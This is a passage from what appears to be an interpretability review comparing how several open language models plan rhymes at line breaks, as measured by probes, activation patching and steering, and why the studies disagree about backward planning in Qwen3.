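| Gemma-3-27B | probe can read the rhyme | new rhyme in 67% of lines | yes, according to Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | a feature for "-ight" rhymes is active | steering often produces the new rhyme | yes, according to Maar and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | probe can read the rhyme | new rhyme in 2% | not measured |
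| Qwen3-32B | probe can read the rhyme | new rhyme in 1% | yes, according to Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | not clear | new rhyme in 7% | disputed |
| Gemma-2-2B | state varies with the rhyme word | no detectable change in the rhyme | not measured |

Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma-2-9B does and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Size may still matter within a model family. In Gemma-3, patching the line break had no effect at 4B or 12B but a large effect at 27B.

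All the open models that clearly use the line break belong to the Gemma families, which suggests that something in their design or training is responsible. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. Differences in how the models divide text into tokens don't seem to fully explain it. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following line break as one token, while Gemma-3 treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also treat them as two and don't use the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma models, although the first lines they print as examples don't end in a comma.

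The method probably explains little of the difference among open models, because patching and steering agree for the largest model in each family. The method matters more when comparing open models with Claude, because researchers have changed selected features or added a steering vector in Claude but have not published the same whole-state patches. Methods based on features may also make rhyme look more special than it is. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that small models have distinct groups of features for rhymes but not for code types or cooking terms. The paper could therefore look for planning sites only in rhyme, and it notes that the models may plan in other areas in ways this method can't detect.

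Much of the disagreement about Qwen3 comes from how researchers test for backward planning. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and check whether the second line still suggests the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and check whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. With the first test, researchers can mistake a shared topic for planning, and with the second they can miss weak planning because the steering already pushes the model towards the new rhyme, whatever the line says. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favoured backward planning. Both sets of results would make sense if these models plan for a rhyme only weakly, or only in the last few words of the line.
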